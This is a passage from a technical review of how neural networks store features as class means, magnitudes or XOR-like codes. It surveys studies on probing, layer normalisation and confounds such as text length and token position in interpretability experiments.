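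They tested the approximation on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Networks trained on the images reached about 94% accuracy. Networks trained on artificial images, drawn from Gaussians with each digit's mean and covariance, scored 2.4 percentage points lower on the real test images. Networks trained on the formulas alone scored another 0.9 points lower. Most of the information these networks use is therefore in the means and covariances, although the experiment doesn't separate their contributions.

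On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the version restricted to means and covariances did slightly better than networks trained on the images, at 37.6% against 34.8%. Both figures are low because these were plain fully connected networks. Quirke and Belrose trained a ConvNeXt network that learned quickly from CIFAR-10 images whose classes had equal means and covariances, so the approximation isn't reliable for modern image networks.

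Fischer and colleagues also built a data set whose two classes cannot be told apart by their means and covariances. Along one axis, class 1 has three quarters of its points around −0.5 and one quarter around 1.5, and class 0 is the mirror image. Both classes have mean 0 and variance 0.8, but the third cumulant is +0.75 for class 1 and −0.75 for class 0. Ordinary networks reached about 96% accuracy, while the version restricted to means and covariances stayed at chance. Adding the third cumulant in the first layer raised that version's accuracy nearly to the level of the ordinary networks.

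A single ReLU with a suitable threshold can begin this conversion. With the threshold at 1, the neuron responds to class 1's outer cluster and to almost nothing in class 0, so the class means differ. The mean outputs are equal if the threshold is 0, because the classes are mirror images of each other, both with mean 0. The bias can therefore determine whether a higher-order code becomes linearly readable in the next layer.

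*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (2024) extends the theory with formulas for carrying means and covariances through a network layer by layer, without running samples. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, track cumulants up to any chosen order K. The squared error of their estimates falls as 1/nᴷ as the width n grows. At width 256 with four hidden layers, their best versions were roughly 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. But the guarantees cover only networks with random weights, and the features that interest us are in trained networks.

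Wu and colleagues also found that their method needs special treatment of terms in which the same neuron appears more than once, such as its variance. As a random network gets wider, the covariance between two different neurons typically shrinks, but the variance of a single neuron doesn't. The effect of a neuron's variance on its mean output therefore matters at every width.

Mixing cumulants of different orders can also limit what a network can compute. In *Symmetry and Generalisation in Neural Approximations of Renormalisation Transformations*, Ashworth, Liò and Caso (2025) trained networks to add two independent random numbers and divide by √2, which rescales each cumulant separately. They proved that a small network with symmetric weights, no biases and a quadratic activation can't do this exactly, because the activation always adds some of the variance to the mean.

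Networks also learn statistics of different orders at different times. In *Sliding down the stairs* (2024), a two-layer network learned to separate two classes first by their means, then by their covariances and finally by higher cumulants, with long plateaus in between. An early checkpoint may therefore show only a mean code even if the finished network also uses the others. *Learning from higher-order statistics, efficiently* (2023) reports that neural networks learn from higher cumulants efficiently, while methods that use fixed random features do not.

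### The country feature from layer to layer

In the puzzle network, a linear code disappears and returns within three layers. The table combines the plane solver's and the XOR team's measurements.

| Place in the network | What the classifier used | Accuracy for "country" |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the layer before | all neurons, linear probe | 99% |
| Puzzle layer, before the ReLU | 53 mostly negative neurons, linear probe | 98.1% |
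| Puzzle layer, before the ReLU | the other 11 neurons, linear probe | 47.6% |
| Puzzle layer, before the ReLU | distance from the centre | 93.1% |
| Puzzle layer, after the ReLU | all neurons, linear probe | 43–44.5% |
| Puzzle layer, after the ReLU | distance from the centre | 94.8% |
| Output of the layer after | all neurons, linear probe | 96% |

Before the ReLU, the layer holds two copies of the feature: a mean code in 53 neurons whose values are negative for nearly every text, and the distance code in the plane. The ReLU sets the 53 neurons to zero, which deletes the mean code and leaves the distance code almost unchanged. The distance code was already present before the ReLU, so the ReLU did not create it from the mean code. Since the pre-activations are a linear map of the previous layer's output, that layer must have contained both copies too.

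The next layer turns distance back into a mean code. The plane solver examined the 16 neurons in that layer that matter most for "country" and found that each one divides the plane along a line. Each neuron outputs zero on the side nearer the centre, and on the other side its output grows with a text's distance from the line. The neurons respond to different outward directions, so a text far from the centre in any direction activates some of them, while a text near the centre activates few.

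Three such neurons would be enough for layout D. Their directions would be 120 degrees apart, with each neuron's line half a unit from the centre. The central point activates none of them. Every point on the ring lies within 60 degrees of one of the three directions, so it projects at least 1 unit along that direction, and that neuron gives an output of at least 0.5. A linear probe on the sum of the three outputs then separates the classes perfectly.

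With more neurons, the sum follows distance more closely. If every line passes through the centre, the sum varies by 41% around a circle for four evenly spaced neurons, but by only 2% for 16. The plane solver attributed the puzzle network's elliptical boundary to the uneven spacing of its 16 neurons.

The plane solver suspected that the puzzle's makers had trained the network to hide "country" from linear probes at this layer. Other experiments make that plausible. *One axis and two features* describes training a similar network against a linear classifier for "country" on two reserved neurons. The linear AUROC on those neurons fell from about 0.78 to 0.52, while a non-linear probe still reached 0.97. The XOR team tried to store sentiment only as a ring in a layer shared with the other features. Distance from the ring's centre predicted sentiment with 98% accuracy, but a linear probe on the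 whole layer still reached 93% despite training meant to prevent it. Linear copies of a feature seem hard to remove even on purpose, so their complete disappearance, as in the puzzle, may be rare in ordinary networks.

### Where to place the probes

The code one finds for the puzzle feature depends on where one probes. Probing only the pre-activations would reveal a mean code with about 98% accuracy, but the ReLU removes almost all of it, and probing only the same layer's output would reveal no linear code. It therefore helps to probe on both sides of each non-linearity, and in the layers before and after.

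Any linear probe on Wx + b is equivalent to a linear probe on x, so a linear map can't make a feature more linearly readable. Measured accuracy can still rise if one probe was fitted better than the other, but any real rise must come from a non-linearity. In the puzzle network, the recovery in linear accuracy from about 44% to 96% must therefore come from the next layer's ReLU, which agrees with what the plane solver found in that layer's neurons.

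Linear accuracy may fall because the linear map discarded the direction, the ReLU cut it off, or the mean code became a magnitude code. Running a quadratic probe at the same places helps to tell these causes apart. If its accuracy is high before and after the fall, as it probably would be in the puzzle layer, a non-linear copy may have existed all along. But a quadratic probe includes all linear probes, so its high accuracy before the fall could come from the linear copy alone. The plane solver avoided this problem by testing distance separately on the pre-activations.

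Deleting a mean code is easier in the puzzle network than in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. In the puzzle network, each layer's output replaces the previous layer's output. A transformer block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so a ReLU inside the block can't delete a mean code from the stream by setting neurons to zero. The block would have to add the opposite vector to cancel the code.

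### Total length and relative magnitude

Transformers have another non-linearity that affects magnitude codes, called layer normalisation. Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe its main part in three steps:

1. Remove the activation's component along the vector (1, 1, …, 1).
2. Rescale what remains to length 1.
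3. Multiply it by √d, where d is the number of neurons.

After layer normalization, every activation across 768 neurons has length 27.7. Learned weights then rescale and shift each neuron by amounts that are the same for every input. RMSNorm, a variant used in the Llama models, doesn't subtract the mean first.

Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven language models. Normalisation reduced the standard deviation of the activations' lengths by a factor of 10 to 100. A test based on total length can therefore succeed on the residual stream and fail on the normalised copy that the next block receives. If two activations differ only in length, RMSNorm makes them identical. Length in the stream still has an indirect effect, because adding the same vector changes the direction of a short activation more than that of a long one.

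Without its learned weights, RMSNorm preserves the ratio between projections. The table shows its effect when one neuron carries layout B and a second neuron is always 2.

| | Class 1 | Class 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | (±1, 2) | (±3, 2) |
| After | (±0.63, 1.26) | (±1.18, 0.78) |
| Length before | 2.24 | 3.61 |
| Length after | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| First neuron divided by second | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |

The squared length separates the classes before normalisation but carries no information about them afterwards. A useful score for comparisons across a normalisation layer is the squared projection divided by the squared length, (u · x)²/‖x‖². Here it is 0.20 for class 1 and 0.69 for class 0, both before and after normalisation. The learned weights would change these values, but they are a linear map, so one can undo them before computing the score if no scaling weight is zero.

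The second neuron was constant before normalisation and now separates the classes by itself, with means of 1.26 and 0.78. Normalisation has turned a magnitude code into a mean code without a ReLU. In *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, Ni, Guo and colleagues (2024) use the same effect to solve XOR with only linear maps and normalisation. They rotate the square so that one coordinate is 0 for one class and ±0.71 for the other, set the second coordinate to 0.5 for every point, and rescale each point to length 1. The second coordinate becomes 1 for the first class and 0.58 for the other. They also prove that such a network, with three neurons per layer and enough layers, can fit any labelling of a finite set of distinct points. Because normalisation can change the code, probes should also go on both sides of each normalisation layer.

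## Which codes have been found in trained networks

Most of the magnitude and XOR codes described so far come from toy data or from networks deliberately trained to contain them. The clearest exception is the Othello network, where disc colour is an XOR of ownership and turn. Several other studies report features stored in unusual ways in networks that nobody designed to do so, but in most of these cases the class means probably still differ, or nobody has compared them.

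### Tokens stored at different scales

In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a single vector, its hidden state. They used gated recurrent units (GRUs), in which learned gates control how much of each new token enters the state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then had to produce the same tokens in order, receiving each token it produced as its next input. At the marker, the hidden state has to hold the whole sequence. The smallest network, with 48 numbers in its state, repeated 95% of new sequences without a mistake. The 64-number network repeated 97%, and the four larger ones repeated nearly all.

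To find out how the state holds the tokens, Csordás and colleagues edited it and checked whether the network then produced the intended sequence. Two of their edits assume linear storage. They rotate the state, assign each rotated dimension to at most one position in the sequence (or to one pair of neighbouring positions), and copy the chosen dimensions from another sequence's state. A third edit assumes that a token has the same direction at every position and that only its scale depends on the position. To replace token a with token b at position j, it computes

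h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_b − e_a).

Here e_a and e_b are learned vectors for the two tokens, sⱼ holds a learned scale for each dimension, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The main part of sⱼ is an exponential function of j. The table gives the success rates of the edits, followed by the accuracy of two probes meant to read the whole sequence from the state at once.

| Numbers in the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
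|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear edit, single tokens | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Linear edit, pairs of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Scale-based edit | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Non-linear probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

In the two smallest networks, the linear edits almost never work and the scale-based edit usually does. With the exponential decay switched off, the scale-based edit worked only 21% of the time. The scales come from the gates. In the 64-number network, all the gates close gradually as the sequence goes on, so each token enters at a smaller scale than the one before. In the 1,024-number network, different gates shut sharply at different positions, which gives each token its own dimensions.

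The small networks can still repeat the sequence because they decode it one token at a time. The first token has the largest scale and dominates the state, so the network outputs it, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the state. The second token then dominates, and the process repeats.

Csordás and colleagues present this as a counterexample to the strong claim that all features are directions, but it doesn't look like a magnitude code in the sense of layout B. Suppose there are only two tokens, each +1 or −1, and the state is a single number equal to the first token plus 0.4 times the second.

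| First token | Second token | State |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.6 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.6 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.4 |

The second token has a mean code, since its class means are +0.4 and −0.4. But its two values alternate along the line, so a threshold classifies at most three of the four states correctly. A quadratic score does no better, because separating the states takes three sign changes and a quadratic can change sign only twice. Subtracting the first token's contribution leaves a remainder whose sign gives the second token.

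In Garg and colleagues' terms, the second token is linearly represented but not linearly accessible. The successful edit suggests that the same is true of the trained networks, because for a given position and pair of tokens, the edit adds the same vector whatever the rest of the sequence contains, and no fixed vector can flip every example in layout B. Comparing the class means directly in the 48- and 64-number networks would show whether it is.

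The probe scores may also understate how readable the tokens are. A score of 1% presumably counts whole sequences, since a random guess among 30 tokens would be right 3% of the time. A probe that got each of six tokens right half the time would get only 1.6% of whole sequences right.

Storage by scale requires more than a small state. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-number networks that received no feedback while repeating the sequence, a linear probe read 89% of sequences, so a state of that size has room for a code that a linear probe can usually read. The scale-based edit also works on the largest networks, which keep tokens in separate dimensions, so its success is evidence of storage by scale only where the linear edits fail. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could learn something similar but did not test any. They also note that the scheme suits only tasks that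 read a sequence back in a fixed order.

### Circles have distinct class means

GPT-2-small represents the days of the week in a circle, which is a different kind of exception. The first version of the paper reporting this was called *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The published version, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim. According to a footnote, the features are linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and non-linear only in that the subspace has more than one dimension.

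Being one-dimensional is neither necessary nor sufficient for a feature to have a mean code. Layout B needs only one dimension but its class means coincide, while a circle needs two dimensions and its class means usually differ. For example, if the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 with Monday at (1, 0), the seven points add up to zero. The other six days therefore average (−1/6, 0), which is 7/6 away from Monday.

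If the seven days of the week are equally common and evenly spaced on a circle, any division of them into two groups gives different class means. This is because seven is prime, so the corners of a regular seven-sided polygon average to its centre only when all of them are included. On a perfect circle of months, however, the odd-numbered and even-numbered months form two hexagons with the same centre, so comparing class means would not reveal whether a month's number is odd. Lee and Kondor's alternating circles imply that only a polynomial of degree six or higher could read this feature. The same circle does encode "January" by class means.

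Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping similar dictionary entries from sparse autoencoders and plotting what each group reconstructs. GPT-2 has circles for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century, and Mistral 7B has them for days and months. In these plots, the first principal component measures intensity, and the circle widens as intensity grows, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

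The researchers tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly for days and 125 of 144 for months, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 for days and 143 for months. GPT-2 got 8 for days and 10 for months, about what guessing would give. Its circles are readable, but there is no sign that it can calculate with them.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear map from the five leading principal components to the circle. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation for that word. When they tried positions throughout the plane in Mistral, the model's answer changed with the angle. This is good evidence that these models use the circle,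 which an ordinary linear probe with two outputs can read.

It is much less clear how many such features exist. The three GPT-2 circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th out of 1,000 groups on a score that measures how irreducibly two-dimensional a group is. Engels and colleagues say they don't know why they found so few other interpretable ones. The method may have missed some, or there may not be many.

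### Length as a signal of reasoning

In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the most direct claim that a language model's activations carry information in their norm, or length. They had models answer the same questions with and without written-out reasoning and used sparse autoencoders to find the dictionary entries that were most active during reasoning. Across the layers of four models, the norm had a rank correlation of 0.84 to 0.88 with the activity of these entries. Three entropy measures, which describe how spread out the model's internal states, predictions or attention are, had negative or near-zero correlations with that activity.

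That agreement is partly due to depth, because both the norm and the reasoning entries rise steeply in the last quarter of the network, and any two quantities that do so will correlate across layers. A comparison within layer 34 of Qwen3-8B is more informative because it holds depth fixed, and it shows that activations have a larger norm when the model reasons.

Even so, the theory behind the result describes a mean code. The main theorem concerns the difference

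‖h̄_think‖² − ‖h̄_non‖²,

where h̄_think and h̄_non are the mean activations with and without reasoning. If the class means coincided, this would be zero. The theorem assumes that reasoning adds a vector that is nearly perpendicular to the rest of the activation, and Zhang and colleagues report cosines below 0.1 between the two parts. Suppose the rest has length 10 and reasoning adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. The total length rises from 10 to 11.2, but the projection onto the added vector rises from 0 to 5. A linear probe would pick up the larger change, so the obvious missing baseline is a linear probe for reasoning on the same activations.

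Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models' performance depends on the long activations. In the last quarter of the layers, they multiplied the longest activations by 0.1, and performance on reasoning problems fell much more than when they did the same to randomly chosen ones. But multiplying by 0.1 moves a vector of length 100 by 90 and one of length 20 by only 18. The long activations received larger edits, which could account for some of the extra drop in performance.

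Zhang and colleagues also found that the norm correlates with the entropy of the model's final prediction, at 0.52 to 0.67. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (2026) cautions that a large norm does not necessarily mean high entropy, and that norms differ too much between architectures to compare directly. Zhang and colleagues say that the norm does not completely describe reasoning, since it varies with the subject and difficulty of a task.

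### A null result for length, with a gap in it

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested how much linear probes rely on the length of an activation and how much on its direction. They used four data sets covering truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, and seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For each data set and model, they trained one probe on the raw activations, one on the activations rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone. Probes trained on the rescaled activations were about as accurate as those trained on the raw ones, and the length-only probes stayed near chance, so for these concepts the direction carries nearly all the information that a linear probe can use.

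*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It reports that in three models, the averaged activations from human-written and machine-written text have tightly clustered lengths, and it interprets this as support for the view that meaning lies mainly in direction. The classes could still differ in length within that narrow range, so the length-only probe is the better test.

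Neither result rules out a magnitude code along a few axes, because total length is a weak test for such a code in a wide layer. Aparin and Gaintseva's probes exclude a large difference in total length, but they could have missed a code like the one in the puzzle network.

An activation's length can also affect a model's predictions without encoding the concept under study. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly towards a concept, making the steered activations 20% longer reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The steering's effect on the concept changed by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

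In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) edited activations in Pythia-410M by either stretching or shrinking them, or rotating them in a random direction, with both edits moving them the same distance. Moving activations 1 unit raised the model's prediction loss by 0.368 for rotations and by 0.009 for changes in length. On subject–verb agreement, however, moving them 5 units reduced accuracy from 89.5% to 87.9% for rotations and to 69.1% for changes in length.

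They conclude that direction and magnitude have partly different roles, with magnitude mattering more for syntax. The model could still encode grammatical number by class means rather than by length. A random direction among 1,024 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.03 with any given feature direction, so a 5-unit rotation would move the number feature by only about 0.16, which a mean code would survive. Changing the length, by contrast, alters the weight of everything already in the residual stream relative to what later layers add. Lee and Kondor found that linear probes read number from Pythia as well as quadratic ones do, which also favours a mean code. Vardhan and Teja saw a different pattern in models with RMSNorm, so the result may not extend beyond models like Pythia.

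### Where a non-linear probe did better, and where it did not

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's activations before it starts writing can be used to predict whether it will solve a problem. The study compared logistic regression with a small non-linear network and, for GPT-OSS-20B, varied how much reasoning was allowed. A maths problem counted as solved if the most common of five answers was correct, and a coding problem if at least one of five attempts was.

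| Problems and reasoning level | Linear AUROC | Non-linear AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, low | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Maths, medium | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Maths, high | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Coding, low | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Coding, medium | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Coding, high | 0.69 | 0.64 |

On maths, the linear probe did worse at the high reasoning level than at the low one, and the non-linear probe recovered most of that loss. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information about success remains but becomes less linearly separable, which would mean that the code changes within one model. Their other results give this little support. The non-linear probe beat the linear one in only three of the 15 settings they report across seven models, by 0.01, 0.07 and 0.12. When the target was the share of attempts that succeed, the correlation at high reasoning was 0.40 for the linear probe and 0.11 for the non-linear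 one.

A non-linear network can at least approximate any linear probe, so when it scores lower, it was fitted poorly. In the worst case, a coding model, the network scored 0.56 and the linear probe 0.91. Because the fitting is so unreliable, a single gain of 0.12 needs replication. The maths score is also an average over three test sets, and one of them, AIME 2025, has only 30 problems. Even a replicated gain would not show which code the model uses, because a small network can exploit a difference in spread, an interaction or a set of separate clusters. Fitting a quadratic probe and comparing covariances on the same activations would narrow the options.

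*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) supports a mean code for a related feature, whether a model's answer is correct. With the same fifty labelled examples, a class-mean direction and a logistic regression had accuracies within 2.1 percentage points of each other for every model and task. Both methods are linear, so this comparison doesn't test whether a quadratic probe would have been more accurate.

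In studies that compare linear probes with explicitly quadratic ones, the quadratic probes' gains depend heavily on the label. Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial probes for harmful prompts beat linear probes by at most 1.35 points. Lee and Kondor found a large gain for subject–verb agreement, which is an XOR by definition.

In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) looked for interactions without choosing a label. Claflin trained a sparse autoencoder on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, then tried to predict the part of each activation that the autoencoder had failed to reconstruct. The predictor used weighted sums of the autoencoder's features and products of pairs of features. It removed 23.4% of the error, and the weighted sums accounted for 95.5% of that correction.

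The remaining 4.5% is not evidence of XOR codes. Claflin's model predicts the activation from the features, the reverse of what a probe does. A product term in this model represents a shift of the activation in a fixed direction when two features occur together, which is a mean code for the combination, much like the linearly stored XORs in LLaMA.

### How common is each code?

Nobody has measured how common each code is, and these studies can't be pooled into an estimate because their features are not a random sample. Researchers tend to choose labels that a linear probe can read, which makes mean codes look more common than they are. They are also more likely to write up a non-linear code when it surprises them, which makes non-linear codes look more common too.

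In this sample, mean codes have by far the most support. The XOR code for colour in Othello is well established, but it disappears when the discs are relabelled as "mine" and "yours". No study here establishes a magnitude code with equal class means in a language model trained for ordinary use. This is weak evidence against such codes, because few of the studies looked for one. Ponde and colleagues did test covariances when they compared hateful and non-hateful tweets, and found no reliable difference in them or in the means.

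The null results also cover few features. Aparin and Gaintseva used four data sets, but two concern sentiment, so they cover only three concepts. Even if those three were drawn at random from all the concepts a model represents, finding no length code among them would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with length codes for up to 63% of concepts. With 113 randomly drawn concepts, the same result would lower that limit to 2.6%.

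Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) assembled a collection of that size for *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, with 113 yes-or-no tasks ranging from spotting front-page headlines to recognising logical entailment. They tested whether sparse autoencoders improve on logistic regression and several non-linear classifiers trained on activations from Gemma-2-9B, and found no improvement on average. Running a centroid test, a quadratic probe and a length-only probe on all 113 tasks would give the first rough count of codes, although researchers still chose the tasks.

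Any such count would also depend on which properties qualify as features. A model that stores 100 independent features along separate directions has 100 mean codes. These features form 4,950 pairs, and the XOR of each pair has an XOR code unless the model also stores the result. Counting these XORs as features would raise the share of XOR codes in this model from zero to 98%.

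## Sample size, confounds and the order of testing

All the tests share some sources of error, which carry over into any count of codes. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. The analysis did not correct for the many comparisons involved, so it falsely identified parts of the fish's brain as predicting emotional situations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a similar example for language models. A simple probe could partly predict the sentiment of film-review sentences from a version of BERT with random weights, presumably because random weights still pass on which words a sentence contains.

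### What a probe can learn by itself

A flexible probe may learn a task from its training labels even if the network never represented the feature. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a probe to predict it wherever the word occurred. The probe can do this only by recognising each word and memorising its label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task.

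They tested it on parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), using the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's extra 0.1 points are therefore poor evidence of a non-linear code. Shrinking the hidden layer, training on fewer examples and penalising large weights all raised selectivity, but dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, did not consistently raise it. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but 5.4 points more selective.

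*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its control label never changes, so the best solution is pure memorisation. A probe that is good at memorising gets low selectivity even if it doesn't memorise on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead counts the bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. The area under the learning curve, which Quirke and Belrose used, is one version of this measure.

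Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared linear and non-linear probes on 25 language models and six languages. The probes predicted either a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, or its dictionary form ("walk" for "walked"). For inflection, linear probes were more than 90% accurate at most depths in every language but Turkish, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For dictionary form, accuracy started high and fell with depth, and selectivity was close to zero throughout. The non-linear probes were less selective than the linear ones on both tasks.

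Li and Subramani conclude that inflection stays linearly readable throughout the models, and their results support this well. Their claim that word identity becomes increasingly non-linear in deeper layers is less certain, because the non-linear probes' small gains in accuracy came with lower selectivity. The near-zero selectivity is also hard to interpret, because the control task of looking up a label for each word form is almost the same as naming the word. A layer that encoded word identity perfectly would therefore make both tasks easy.

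Control tasks work for words because the same words recur in the training and test data. If every text occurs only once, no probe can predict its random label, so every probe scores 50% on the control task. The experimenter then has to attach the random labels to something that recurs, such as a template or a topic.

### Weights, examples and principal components

A linear classifier with p weights can fit any labelling of p points in general position and half of all labellings of 2p points, by a classical counting result. Roughly the same limits apply to a quadratic probe, which is a linear classifier on squares and products. On 768 neurons, it has 296,065 weights and could fit about half of all random labellings of 592,130 examples. A common rule of thumb is to have ten examples per weight, so the number of examples limits how many principal components a quadratic probe can use.

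| Training examples | Components | Weights in the quadratic probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 | 91 |
| 10,000 | 43 | 990 |
| 100,000 | 139 | 9,870 |
| 2,960,650 | all 768 neurons | 296,065 |

A penalty on large weights or a low-rank probe relaxes these limits, but most researchers with a thousand examples will have to discard dimensions. Choosing which components to keep by their variance can discard the feature. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Li and Subramani found activations as large as 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. If one neuron takes the value 8,000 on 1% of tokens and 0 otherwise, while the other 1,535 neurons each have a variance of 1, that neuron accounts for 99.8% of the total variance. A researcher who kept enough components to explain 95% of the variance would be left with one component that describes only that neuron.

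Standardising each neuron or clipping extreme values removes this problem, but a feature can also lie in ordinary directions with little variance. It is better to pick directions by how much the two class covariances differ along them, using only the training data.

Small samples also make it hard to tell whether a non-linear probe is really more accurate than a linear one. Because both probes classify the same test examples, they can be compared with McNemar's test, which uses only the examples that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If the probes disagree on 10% of examples and differ by one percentage point in accuracy, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 7,800 test examples. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared logistic regression with a network of 20 hidden units at detecting swapped words in a sentence, and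 found that even 16,384 test examples were too few to separate the two. They advise against collecting more data in such cases, since there may be no difference to find.

### Differences in size that come from the data

Differences in text length can look like a magnitude code. Suppose a researcher averages the activations over each text's tokens, and the tokens vary independently around zero. Averaging T tokens divides the variance by T, so texts of 20 tokens have 10% more variance in every direction than texts of 22 tokens. In a layer of 768 equally variable neurons, the squared length of the averaged activation vector would alone separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.91. The effect would be smaller in real layers, where tokens are correlated and a few directions hold much of the variance, but a label correlated with text length could still produce a covariance difference.

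*Verifiable but Not Predictable* (2026) shows how strong a confound text length can be. It tested whether sentence embeddings encode the number of propositions (separate claims) in a text. Token count alone had a correlation of 0.81 with the true number of propositions, higher than the correlations for two of the three probes. After controlling for token count, the probes still had correlations of 0.40 to 0.49. The paper also compares pairs of texts with exactly the same length, which is the simplest control when enough such pairs exist.

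Token position can also be a confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. The real probes had a higher AUROC than this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. The same method works for any confound that divides examples into groups.

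A correlated label is harder to deal with if the researcher hasn't thought of it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) argues that probes for language learners' proficiency picked up the language and topic of the texts instead. Testing the probe on a second data set where the correlated label is distributed differently can expose this.

The most thorough matching experiment studied how a model encodes when it learned something. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of questions about people with made-up names, one set after another. The average activations for the six sets lined up in the order of training. A linear probe could tell names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy, even for names the probe had not been trained on. Both results indicate that the model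 encodes training order by class means.

Recently learned names might simply produce larger activations, and at some token positions they did. The researchers therefore trained a model on two sets and balanced the probe's training data on six statistics of each activation: its length, its largest value and the first four moments of its values. They divided each statistic into bins and discarded examples until every combination of bins held the same number from each set. Discarding data can weaken a probe, so they trained a comparison probe on a random sample of the same size. At eight of the last ten token positions, the balanced probe did about as well as the comparison probe. When they instead balanced seven statistics of the model's output, the results again changed only at the other two positions.

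The experiment makes overall size an unlikely explanation at most positions. But all six statistics describe the whole activation, so they would miss a difference in size along one axis. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also balanced the training data but not the test data. Matching on many statistics at once requires a lot of data. With 15 bins for each of six statistics, there are 11.4 million possible combinations but only 12,800 training examples.

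The same study shows why it is risky to rely on principal components. In the two-set model, the leading components did not separate the sets at all. In the six-set model, the plane that best showed the order of the six averages accounted for only 1.13% of the variance in the activations.

### Erasure as a test of form

A researcher can also find out what form a code takes by removing one kind of difference between the classes at a time and training new probes after each removal. The first step equalises the class means, and the second also equalises the covariances. If a non-linear probe still works after the first step, the means can't be the whole explanation. If one still works after the second, there may be a higher-order code.

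As *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues, it is essential to train new probes after the erasure. A probe trained before the erasure will usually fail afterwards, but that shows only that the direction it used has been removed.

Whether a feature can be read also depends on the probe. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, removed gender from word vectors to stop a classifier with a particular kernel from recovering it. A kernel is a measure of similarity that lets a linear method draw curved boundaries. For polynomial kernels, the accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel and settings fell to 59% on average, but a classifier with different settings still reached 98%, and a network with one hidden layer reached 97%. A claim that a feature has been fully removed should therefore name the probes that failed to find it.

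Equalising covariances can also add information about the label. The exact method, which Quirke and Belrose call QLEACE, gives each class its own affine map, chosen so that all classes end up with the same mean and covariance while the data move as little as possible. In layout B it works perfectly, because it doubles class 1 and multiplies class 0 by two thirds, so both end up at ±2. It adds information in the following example, which has balanced classes.

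| Class | Values before | Values after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (75% of cases), ±1 (25%) | 0 (75%), ±1.5 (25%) |
| 0 | ±1 | ±0.75 |

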